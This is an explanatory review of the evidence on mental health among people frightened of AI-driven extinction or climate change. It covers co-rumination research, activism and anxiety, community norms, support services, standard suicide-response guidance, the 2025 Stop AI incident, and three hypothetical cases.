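*Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change*, a 2024 review, looked outside academic journals and found 24 programmes, most of them in the United States or the United Kingdom. None reported formal evaluation methods, though three mentioned selected positive results.

The only randomised trial among these evaluations, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, was a 2026 pilot that compared a control group with elementary school pupils who made art and held philosophical discussions about climate change. Eco-anxiety and rumination fell during the study, but no more in the programme than in the control group. It's somewhat reassuring that discussing the threat didn't make the children more anxious, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

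### How talking could help or backfire

Many people who fear extinction have nobody to talk to about it. Nye compared believing in McPherson's forecast to "being a pariah". In a group, people with this fear don't need to explain why they're frightened or prove they're sane. They may also feel free to be sad, which is hard among colleagues who are working on the problem or relatives who change the subject.

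The main worry is co-rumination, which means repeatedly going over problems and bad feelings with another person without moving towards a solution. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term in a 2002 study of 608 schoolchildren. Children who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more signs of depression and anxiety. Youth Today's *Prospective Associations of Co-Rumination With Friendship and Emotional Adjustment* (2007) summarises a later study in which Rose's team followed young people over time. Among girls, co-rumination predicted closer friendships and also more depression and anxiety, and these changes led to more co-rumination. Among boys, it predicted closer friendships but not more depression or anxiety.

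If support groups work in the same way, their members might find it hard to notice the harm, because they would like each other more as they felt worse.

Other studies of teenagers suggest a weaker or more complicated effect. *Clarifying co-rumination* followed 83 girls and found that those who co-ruminated more had more depressive symptoms at the time, but co-rumination didn't predict how their symptoms changed later. In *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress*, support from a best friend was linked to less anxiety about as strongly as co-rumination was linked to more (standardised coefficients of −0.20 and 0.19). A group that offered plenty of both might therefore leave its members no better off on average.

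Most people in the existential-risk community are adults, among whom co-rumination has been studied much less. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (Denson, Moulds and Grisham, 2026) surveyed 495 British adults. People who co-ruminated more were less lonely but more anxious, and no more depressed. The links were mostly small, and the survey was cross-sectional, so it may be that anxiety leads people to talk about their problems more.

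#### Experiments with pairs of friends

In *The Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Consequences of a New Experimental Manipulation of Co-Rumination*, Tudder, Wilkinson and colleagues asked 172 pairs of student friends to spend eight minutes discussing the most stressful problem in one friend's life. They told 90 pairs to go over the problem several times, speculate about its causes and consequences, and dwell on the bad feelings. The other 82 pairs talked about it as they normally would. The pairs who co-ruminated felt more upset and ruminated more, but they found their friends more responsive.

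Both sets of pairs discussed a stressful problem, so the difference came from how they talked about it, not from raising the subject. This is good evidence that the way people talk affects their mood immediately afterwards, but the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

Sad people who are alone usually end up in a worse mood when told to dwell on their feelings than when told to think about something else. *Rumination Versus Distraction* found no such difference among 135 pairs of friends. Perhaps having a friend in the room is distracting or comforting enough to cancel out the effect.

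In Tudder's experiment only one person had the problem, so the friend could offer a calmer view of it, whereas everyone in an extinction support group has the same problem. Tudder and colleagues also cite research in which people whose friends co-ruminated became distressed as if the problem were their own. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* gives another reason for caution about groups in which everyone is low. Among pairs of friends with relatively many depressive symptoms, more support went with rising symptoms over time, while among less depressed pairs it went with falling symptoms. The researchers suspected that co-rumination explained the rise but hadn't measured it.

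Groups can also reward despair. If members treat the most pessimistic person as the most honest, someone whose forecast has improved may keep quiet about it. The Undenial Club could have this problem, because a calm person in a group about overcoming denial can seem to still be in denial. Valentine described something similar on LessWrong, where he thought each account of the danger had to be more horrifying than the last. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in support groups.

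### Whether action cures anxiety

Campaigners often say that action is the antidote to anxiety. Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this claim in *Climate change anxiety and mental health* by surveying 284 American students in late 2020. The students completed the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm. They also answered questions about climate anxiety and how often they had done things such as joining a protest or organising a petition.

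One part of the climate anxiety questionnaire covers rumination, crying, and trouble sleeping or concentrating, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point on this scale was associated with 3.3 more points on the PHQ-8 among the less active students, but only 0.9 more among the more active students, an association that could be due to chance. The researchers concluded that collective action may protect anxious people from depression.

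This result is fragile. Schwartz and colleagues ran eight tests of whether action weakened a link between climate anxiety and symptoms, and only this one was significant (p = 0.037). If action really had no such effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The pattern also accounted for just 1.3% of the variation in depressive symptoms, and there was no similar pattern for general anxiety. Overall, the more active students were no less depressed or anxious than the others, and they were considerably more anxious about the climate. The Medical Xpress headline *Collective action helps young adults deal with climate change anxiety* (2022) is therefore too strong. In that article, Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, emphasised that activists have like-minded people to discuss their feelings with. If she's right, some of the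 benefit may come from being with those people rather than from campaigning.

Other surveys have found that activists are more distressed. *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, a Canadian study, found that people who took part in more collective action had more psychological distress, while those who did more on their own had less. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more active group worried more and had poorer mental health, although they felt more able to make a difference. Distress may have led people to activism, or activism may have made them more distressed.

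#### A year with activists and volunteers

*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in the United Kingdom for a year. At the start, 151 described themselves as environmental activists or volunteers, and the other 90 were neither. The table shows how many points higher or lower the activists and volunteers scored than the others on each questionnaire at each follow-up, after adjustment for starting scores and background.

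| Measure | Difference at six months (95% confidence interval) | Difference at twelve months (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 higher (4.1 to 7.1) | 2.2 higher (0.0 to 4.5) |
| Symptoms of depression and anxiety | 3.7 lower (0.4 to 7.1) | 1.1 lower (from 6.2 lower to 3.9 higher) |
| Connection with other people | 6.4 higher (2.9 to 10.0) | 0.2 lower (from 5.1 lower to 4.7 higher) |
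| Hope about the climate | 11.1 higher (7.1 to 15.1) | 1.9 higher (from 5.4 lower to 9.2 higher) |
| Distress about the climate | 5.4 higher (1.4 to 9.4) | 4.2 lower (from 10.2 lower to 1.8 higher) |
| Trouble in daily life from climate feelings | 0.7 lower (from 3.0 lower to 1.6 higher) | 5.5 lower (2.3 to 8.8) |

After six months, the activists and volunteers felt better in general. The activists had also become more distressed about the climate, unlike the volunteers, whose work was more about protecting particular places. After a year, both groups' feelings about the climate interfered less with daily life, but they had lost their advantage in connection and hope, and their advantage in wellbeing was barely distinguishable from zero.

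An activist may enjoy the people they campaign with while learning how bad the situation is. The study found some evidence of this. Participants who felt more connected to others by six months tended to have higher wellbeing at a year, but also more distress about the climate. This resembles the mixed effects of co-rumination, although the researchers didn't measure how participants talked to each other.

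The study can't show what happens when a frightened person takes up campaigning, because the activists were already involved when it began. The early gain in wellbeing, measured on a scale from 7 to 35, is surprisingly large for people who hadn't started anything new. Only 53% of participants answered the final survey. The middle survey took place in the summer of the hottest year on record, when some British climate activists faced long prison sentences. The heat and the prison sentences could explain much of the extra distress.

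#### Accounts from people who work on AI

For AI, the evidence consists of personal accounts. Rodriguez reports that some people in Greenberg's survey (she doesn't say how many) became less anxious once they began concrete work, and found having something to do more bearable than "passive dread".

sam, the LessWrong user whose anxiety about extinction faded, is a longtime PauseAI volunteer who tells every new volunteer that action is the antidote to anxiety. His own history is less simple. During the year in which his fear was growing, he was already donating money, helping with AI safety projects and volunteering for PauseAI online. One evening he broke down sobbing because he felt he wasn't doing enough. He then started a local group in Phoenix, Arizona. He has social anxiety and expected people to mock him when he handed out flyers, but almost everyone was nice and he had fun. After a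 single meeting with him, his state representative drafted a bill on AI transparency.

A year of donations and online tasks didn't stop sam's fear from growing. He felt better after he did something in public that he had dreaded and it went well, which is roughly how exposure therapy works. This probably relieved his fear of other people more directly than his fear of extinction. He still thinks it's more likely than not that everyone will die soon, and writes that he is now "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't". He also had unusual success, and a campaigner whose representatives never reply may feel quite different.

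Time may have helped him too. Another LessWrong reader found that the prospect of extinction stopped feeling raw about 18 months after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, and didn't attribute this to activism. A third person had become calmer by turning away from AI, but the anxiety came back when they decided to get involved again. This time, meeting calm, determined people at a PauseAI conference and talking about the risk with friends at home helped.

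#### Burnout and who becomes an activist

Campaigning can exhaust people. Schwartz and colleagues cite research by Chen and Gorski on the psychological harm activism can cause, particularly when the issue affects activists personally, as extinction would. They also cite evidence that distress can grow when a campaign fails. Pause campaigners may be especially prone to this distress, since AI companies keep releasing stronger models despite the protests. The activists whom Thompson and colleagues interviewed described ridicule, frustration and burnout. One tried to put as much energy as possible into the cause and then disengage from it completely.

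Even if activists were happier than other worried people, the reason could be that people who are coping well find it easier to become activists. In Thompson's study, the activists and volunteers already had higher wellbeing when they answered the first survey, although earlier activism may have raised it for some of them. The most distressed students in Schwartz's survey seemed motivated to act but often felt paralysed, and they gave few details of any collective action. One of them wished there were a climate group to talk to, but found it hard to meet people during the pandemic.

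*Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British study, found that people with more climate anxiety were more likely to be activists. People who are frightened of the threat but otherwise doing fairly well may be the most likely to join a campaign. Someone who is too depressed to leave the house probably can't follow advice to get involved, and may feel guilty about that.

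### What may separate helpful groups from harmful ones

The clearest evidence concerns how people talk after someone has raised a fear. Tudder's experiment suggests that people feel worse if they go over the fear again and explore their feelings about it than if they talk as they normally would. A group could give each person ten minutes and then ask what they want to do that week, whether or not it involves AI. Macy's workshops and the Secular Solstice are both planned to move people on from despair, whereas the second half of the Tacoma meetings seems to have stayed on it. However, no experiment has compared these formats, and the eight-minute conversations between friends in Tudder's experiment were very different from a monthly meeting of strangers.

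It may also help if some members are doing well. The study of depressed pairs of friends and the story of the campaigner encouraged by calm people at the conference both suggest this, though the study involved teenagers and the story is one person's experience. A group that advertises only to people in despair may struggle to find members who are doing well, particularly if people leave once they feel better. Morrow's group lost her after she had become one of the people who helped others.

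Campaign groups may do less harm if their members can succeed at something within a few weeks, such as handing out 200 flyers. Volunteers can control whether they do that, but not whether countries sign a treaty. This is mostly a guess from sam's account and the research on failed campaigns. It would also fit the difference between activists and volunteers in Thompson's study.

Doing other things together could also help. One of Thompson's activists valued a group chat whose members were "not just being angry together" but also went into nature and took holidays as a group. Members of such a group can still see each other in weeks when they can't face talking about the threat.

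What people say as they leave a meeting is not a reliable guide to whether the group helps them. In Tudder's experiment, the friends who co-ruminated were more upset but found each other more responsive, so members could sincerely praise a meeting that had made them feel worse. Organisers would learn more by asking members two or three days later how they have slept and how often they have been afraid.

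## How communities should respond to members in distress

Organisers, employers and well-known writers in the existential-risk community affect how people cope with their fear, even if they never run a support group. For example, they choose how to phrase a warning and whether to praise a colleague who answers messages at midnight. Hardly anyone has tested the effects of these choices, and people in the community disagree about several of them.

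### What to say in public

Two prominent AI researchers have said that people who warn of AI doom are harming their audience. The Decoder describes posts that an X user copied from PauseAI's Discord server, in which one person reported months of grief and another reported trouble sleeping, eating and focusing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by comparing people who spread such fears to apocalyptic cults and arguing that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". François Chollet, then at Google, said he sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement. Others told him they weren't saving because AI would soon make everyone rich.

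The distress in those posts was probably real, but a critic of the movement chose them, so they don't show how common such distress was. They also fit LeCun's argument only partly, because people who join a campaign's server haven't completely given up.

More recent critics worry that warnings can drive people to violence. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's server over two years, none of which, PauseAI said, explicitly called for violence. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes a similar argument about an earlier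 case. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on campaign groups merely for existing. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns can also push some of them towards extremes. Such attacks are too rare to reveal much about how warnings affect most people, but serious enough for campaigns to plan for.

The main defence of warnings is that people have a right to know about a danger to their lives. Doctors once had a similar dispute about cancer diagnoses. In a 1961 survey, about 90% of American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% preferred to tell them. The comparison supports honesty only up to a point, because a patient has usually gone to the doctor for an answer and leaves with a treatment plan, whereas someone who sees a viral post about extinction may have been looking for something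 else.

Some critics say there is no real danger to report. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim that humanity is heading for extinction soon "absolutely preposterous". If he's right, the warnings frighten people for nothing, but if the risk is above 10% within a decade, as Hubinger estimates, keeping quiet would be far worse than frightening people. The two sides therefore can't agree on whether to warn people until they agree roughly how big the risk is.

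They could still agree on how to do it. Hamiel wants people who predict extinction to explain how it would happen, and notes that losing power to AI is very different from being dead. A speaker can say which outcome they mean, when they expect it by, and how unsure they are. Someone who privately puts the risk at 15% but tells an audience "we're all going to die" frightens people more than their own estimate justifies. In the British climate study, concern barely predicted later mental illness, so a plain statement of the risk probably does most listeners little harm. That finding is less reassuring about listeners who are already very anxious.

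Many campaigners also try to give people something to do, and research on health campaigns supports this. A 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages changed people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations, and by more when they included advice on how to respond. However, the meta-analysis measured persuasion, not distress. A smoker who is scared of cancer can also lower their own risk by quitting, while writing to a senator changes the writer's chance of survival very little. It's more honest to say that the letter might help a little than to promise that it will cure the fear.

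Audiences under 18 need more care. A 15-year-old can't change careers or vote, and may not be able to find a therapist without a parent's help. But teenagers already see warnings about AI online, and if adults say nothing, they may try to make sense of the warnings with a chatbot or strangers on Discord. A reasonable compromise is to answer teenagers' questions truthfully, mention that experts disagree, and leave out vivid descriptions of how everyone would die. A speaker at a school could also tell teachers the topic in advance and let pupils leave without giving a reason. Recruiting frightened teenagers as campaigners is harder to defend, because they may feel that refusing would make them responsible for the outcome.

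### What the community admires

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people can come to believe they earn respect by working harder than everyone else, and may keep doing so after others have stopped admiring it. He doubted that anyone wants a community where people compete to exhaust themselves the most. One person who moved into a job in effective altruism and was unhappy in it for years said it seemed normal to continue because many of their friends were also suffering and kept working.

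The argument for praising long hours is that there may not be much time left, and some people do achieve more when they are hard on themselves. Greenberg agrees that harsh self-criticism often works as motivation, but says it does a lot of psychological harm and may end in burnout. He calls it "dirty fuel", a term he borrows from Stephen Zerfas. People are afraid to give it up because it has always got the work done, so he suggests trying other kinds of motivation, such as working with a friend or planning a reward, on small tasks first. Managers can help by praising good results without mentioning that someone gave up a weekend to achieve them, and by taking holidays themselves.

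#### Calm and distress

How frightened someone is of AI is a poor guide to how well they understand the danger. A surgeon who has done an operation 500 times is calmer than the patient and knows more about what could go wrong. Some people still take calm as a sign that a person hasn't understood, and Rodriguez describes their reasoning: if the world is on fire, someone who feels calm can't have taken it in. Anyone who wants to know whether a colleague understands the risk can ask them to explain it.

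Admiring calm can also make it harder for frightened people to speak up. Yudkowsky's remark that behaving wildly because the world is ending is a "skill issue" may help someone who can learn the skill, but it may shame someone who is already failing at it. Scammell and DivineMango's high ideal is wellbeing that would survive even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero. Few people will manage that, and those who don't should still be able to tell their friends they're frightened. Katja Grace, whose advice is also in their collection, asks people to respond with kindness and curiosity to worries that sound wrong to them, because it is embarrassing to be the one who is alarmed.

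#### Pensions and children

The title of *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) comes from a remark about colleagues, and many readers were more interested in the pensions than in the rest of the post. There are serious arguments for not saving. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that people who think humanity's survival may depend on stopping AI should put a lot of their time and money into stopping it. One argument in *How much money should we be saving for retirement* is that someone who retires decades from now will be almost a different person, so only people within about ten years of retirement need to save. But the same discussion mentions people who save more because they expect powerful AI soon and think it might make shares in AI companies rise enormously. A commenter on *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the EA Forum copy of Tobes's post, pointed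 out that rules based on how much money a person has often ignore retirement accounts, which usually benefits the saver.

A pension can be a good bet even for someone with a high P(doom). Suppose a 35-year-old pays in £100, her employer adds £100, and the money grows by 3% a year above inflation for 30 years:

£200 × 1.03³⁰ ≈ £485

If she thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will die before she retires, the expected value is still about £243. It falls to £100 only when that chance reaches 79%. This calculation ignores tax and whether she may need the £100 now, but it also ignores how much more the money would matter to her at 70 if she had saved nothing else.

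Deciding whether to have children is harder because no calculation like this can settle it, and people can't always reverse the decision later. Rodriguez said some people in the field wonder whether to delay having children or not have any, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. In an essay in Scammell and DivineMango's collection, Justis compares a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse with a roughly 1% lifetime chance of dying in a car crash and a 14% chance of dying of cancer. Parents live with such risks, so Justis thinks AI shouldn't change most people's life plans much. Scammell and DivineMango think the argument only works for people who put the chance of near-term doom below about 40%.

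Friends can discuss these questions without treating a person's answers as a test of sincerity. Someone who is panicking should postpone any decision that is hard to undo, such as leaving university.

### Support services, and why people don't use them

In 2026, a writer on the EA Forum who was anxious about AI proposed several kinds of help for AI safety workers, including a vetted network of therapists who understand the field, small peer support circles, training for managers, and better mental health benefits from employers. The writer didn't claim to know which would work.

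Bella's therapist treated her fear as irrational. A therapist who already knew the arguments could have spared her that bad start. Two directories list such therapists, but the writer hadn't found them very useful when looking for a therapist. A commenter who works in mental health doubted that there were enough clinicians to specialise in a field this small, and recommended training lay people instead. Peer circles are cheap and could start next week, but they risk co-rumination. Another commenter had worked in a different safety-critical industry, where staff from separate companies met regularly to work on shared safety problems. These meetings weren't support groups, but the commenter had felt less alone with the problems. A similar group might suit researchers who would never join a circle to talk about their feelings.

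Managers, unlike therapists, can change a distressed person's workload. Courses such as Mental Health First Aid generally make trainees more knowledgeable and confident, but there is little evidence that the training improves the mental health of the people they help. Managers might gain more from a short list of practical instructions, such as how to arrange sick leave and what to do in an emergency, than from a course. Researchers between fellowships have no employer benefits and may need therapy more than people with permanent jobs. Funders could therefore include money for therapy in individual grants.

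One commenter suggested paying for sports teams. An organiser would enter a few teams in local leagues, hand out flyers at AI safety offices and invite people to play for ten weeks. The commenter, who had enjoyed playing football in a park with people from the field, guessed that this would cost a few thousand dollars. It's among the easier ideas to try, and the trials of exercise and group activities give some reason to expect it to help. The commenter thought it would work mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has enough people to fill a team. If everyone on the team works on AI, they may talk about AI over drinks afterwards. Leaving a few places for people from other jobs would make that less likely.

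#### Unused help

New services may not help much if people don't use existing ones. A coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years reported about a dozen enquiries outside conferences, and took on fewer than half of those people as clients. A chat channel for coaches and therapists in the community had 122 members, and one directory listed 80 providers. But the coach also reported making little effort to find clients, so this one case is weak evidence that other providers get few enquiries.

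People may not use the available support for several reasons. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead wrote that its free programme had trouble reaching people who don't read the forums. Others may think their problems aren't bad enough, or worry about sharing secrets with a coach they also meet at parties. Some may be too exhausted to compare 80 profiles in a directory. If that is the main obstacle, paying someone to recommend two suitable therapists and book the first appointment would help more than another directory. The directories could test this by asking providers how many free places they have and asking users where they gave up.

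#### How much work the field is losing

Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated that AI safety loses 6 to 7% of its output to poor mental health, with an 80% confidence interval of about 3 to 13%. The EA Forum writer who asked for the estimate had only skimmed the calculation but guessed that the true loss was larger.

A 6.5% loss among about 1,100 full-time workers equals the work of about 70 people. In Greenberg's survey, 52% of respondents said their difficulties hurt their productivity at least moderately. If all the loss came from that half, each of them would be losing about 12.5% of their output, or five hours in a 40-hour week. That is plausible, but nobody measured it, and the survey also included people who work on animal welfare and global health.

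A commenter who agreed with most of the proposals objected that stress and hard work partly have the same cause, since people who think the stakes are enormous both work harder and worry more. A researcher who works 50 hours a week and loses five of them to worry still gets more done than a calm colleague who works 40. If she became calm by caring less, her output might fall. This is a good reason not to count all 6 to 7% as output that the field could recover. The objection applies much less to treating insomnia, which needn't change what a researcher thinks about AI.

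Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said that results from earlier groups suggested a gain of four to eight hours of productivity a week. That is hard to reconcile with the estimated loss of 6.5%, which is only 2.6 hours in a 40-hour week, unless the program's participants are much worse off than average.

Lost research output is a poor way to decide who gets help. A frightened parent or an unemployed volunteer who produces no AI safety research may be suffering more than a researcher. Lost output may still persuade funders, and one writer guessed that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars to recover one percentage point of it.

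### The limits of friends, employers and organisers

A friend can listen, bring dinner and come along to a first appointment. They shouldn't become the only person who knows how bad things are, because at some point they will be asleep, on holiday or struggling themselves. If a member rings an organiser every night, the organiser can kindly say that they can't be available every night and help the member find someone else to talk to as well.

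Employers have a conflict of interest. A manager who knows that a researcher is depressed can reduce her workload, but may also decide whether to renew her contract. Because the field is small, her future employers might also ask that manager for a reference. Many people will therefore hide their distress from even a kind manager. Employers can still help by paying for an outside therapist and learning only the total number of sessions staff used, or by offering reduced hours without asking for a diagnosis.

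Organisers shouldn't promise to keep everything secret. Before a support circle begins, they can say that they won't repeat what people tell them unless someone's life may be in danger. In a small community, leaving out a name may not be enough to hide who someone is, because a description like "a researcher in Oxford whose grant has just ended" could identify one person.

Some people depend on the community for their job, their home and most of their friends. This has advantages, particularly for people whose relatives think their fears are absurd. One commenter outside the main centres said it was "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety with so little understanding from anyone nearby. But a person who burns out could lose their salary and their room in the same month, and would have to ask the same people for help with both. The unhappy worker whose friends all carried on had planned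 to fall back on family support and an earlier career working with children, but neither was possible when the time came. Organisations can make leaving easier by giving long notice when they end a contract, and by not renting rooms to their own staff. Members can keep up a friendship or a hobby unrelated to AI.

Campaign groups also have an incentive to recruit people in distress. A frightened person who comes to a meeting for comfort may leave with a list of tasks, and someone crying in a room full of volunteers will find it hard to say no. Some people do feel better once they have something to do, so it would be wrong to hide the campaign from them. But organisers can keep sign-up sheets out of events advertised as support and mention volunteering a week or two later. They should also make clear that anyone may keep coming without joining.

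### When someone may be suicidal

The evidence suggests that asking someone about suicide doesn't put the idea in their head, as many people fear. In a 2005 trial, Madelyn Gould and colleagues gave 2,342 high school students in New York State a questionnaire, which included questions about suicide for a randomly chosen group. Two days later, 4.7% of those asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before were no worse off for being asked. A 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies of adults and adolescents, and none found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Most of these studies used questionnaires or interviews by researchers, so they are less direct evidence about a question from a friend. But official guidance for the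 public, including that of the US National Institute of Mental Health, also recommends asking directly.

For a lay organiser, the institute's advice comes to roughly this:

1. Ask in private and in plain words, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A vague question such as "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?" invites the answer no.
2. Listen without arguing or lecturing. The organiser doesn't need to discuss whether AI will kill everyone.
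3. Ask whether the person has a plan, a time in mind and the means to carry it out. Help to put distance between them and anything they might use. If the danger is immediate, call the emergency services and stay with them until help arrives.
4. Connect them with help. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123. The organiser can make the call together with the person, and can help them tell a relative or doctor.
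5. Get in touch again the next day and over the following weeks.

Online moderators should ask early on where the person is, because an ambulance can't go to a username.

Some of the usual warning signs of suicide are easy to miss in the existential-risk community. A person at risk may say there's no future, stop making plans or give away things they value. Someone who expects human extinction may do the first two without wanting to die, and many effective altruists give away a lot of money. A friend who hears "none of this will matter by Christmas" could reasonably think it's about AI. The only way to find out is to ask whether the person is thinking about suicide, and someone who only meant AI can say so.

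### Stop AI in November 2025

Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco that uses civil disobedience, had to deal with a member who frightened the others. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner had often said that AI might kill his sister, and friends thought he was under great strain. On 16 November, he argued with other organisers over the wording of a message. The group's leader, Matthew Hall, says that Kirchner demanded access to its money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kirchner apologised the next day. Hall says Kirchner also said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

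Members blocked Kirchner's access to the money, told the police they were worried, and expelled him. They were still in contact with him on Thursday evening and didn't think he was an immediate threat. On Friday they found his home unlocked and empty, so they alerted the police again and warned the major AI companies. WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices* reports that OpenAI told staff to stay inside and circulated pictures of the man it was worried about. A senior member of its security team later said there was no sign of an active threat. Goldman reported in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing.

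Stop AI was right to take the alleged assault seriously and to warn people who might be in danger, even though this was bound to embarrass the movement. But expelling a distressed person can cut him off from the people most likely to notice that he is getting worse. A group can bar someone from its meetings while a relative or outside friend keeps in touch with him, and it can ask a local mental health crisis team for advice on the first day. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a volunteer group has no power to detain anyone. An adviser to Stop AI later wrote that they felt responsible for missing how far Kirchner might go.

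Stop AI's public statement told Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he hadn't crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the EA Forum thought this was badly out of place on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety, and wrote that Kirchner must never work on AI issues again. Another reader took the remark about the line to mean only that he hadn't yet hurt anyone, although the group had just accused him of assault. People in crisis need to hear that they can still have a decent life, but a group doesn't have to take them back for them to hear it. The slogan helped nobody, and a relative could have passed on the rest of the message privately.

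PauseAI US tries to prevent such cases. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, and it rejects protest signs that someone could read as a threat. It stopped working with Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. These measures protect the organisation, but the people it turns away can go elsewhere. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had joined Stop AI's online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. That was the right answer, but a moderator could also have asked him privately why he wanted to know, though he might have ignored the message.

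### Three hypothetical cases

Owen, 19, comes to a rationalist meetup two weeks after reading Coxon's resignation post. He has barely slept since, and he wants to leave university because a degree seems pointless. He asks the organiser whether everyone is going to die. She tells him that she thinks there's about a 10% chance, that people she respects give much higher and much lower numbers, and that she sleeps fine. She asks who else he has talked to, and suggests that he decide nothing about university for a month and see a doctor if he still can't sleep next week. She invites him to a board games night on Thursday. She doesn't mention that her friend's campaign needs volunteers, because although volunteering might help him, it can wait until he's sleeping again.

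Marta, 34, does alignment research on a six-month contract. She works until midnight, has begun to miss meetings and says she feels nothing when an experiment succeeds. Her manager, who used to praise her stamina in front of the team, moves one of her two projects to a colleague and lets a conference deadline pass. He also tells her in writing that her renewal won't depend on her hours. He gives her the details of a therapist the organisation pays for, who doesn't report to him, and she takes two weeks off. If she comes back rested, the workload was probably the main problem and should stay lower. If she feels just as low during the break, she may have depression and needs a professional assessment.

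Jonas, 26, volunteers for a pause campaign. One Friday he gives his guitar to another member and writes in the group chat that nothing will matter after the weekend. The others assume he means a model that a company is about to release. Ines, who runs the group, phones him and asks if he's thinking about killing himself. He says yes, and tells her he has a plan for that night. He begs her not to tell anyone. She tells him she can't keep this secret, asks where he is and stays on the line while another organiser calls the emergency services from a second phone. Neither organiser mentions it in the group chat.

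Ines visits Jonas the following week and asks what he'd like the others to know. He wants them to hear only that he's been ill. She takes him off the leafleting rota and tells him he still has his place in the Wednesday football team. On Tuesday evening she texts to ask whether he'd like a lift.
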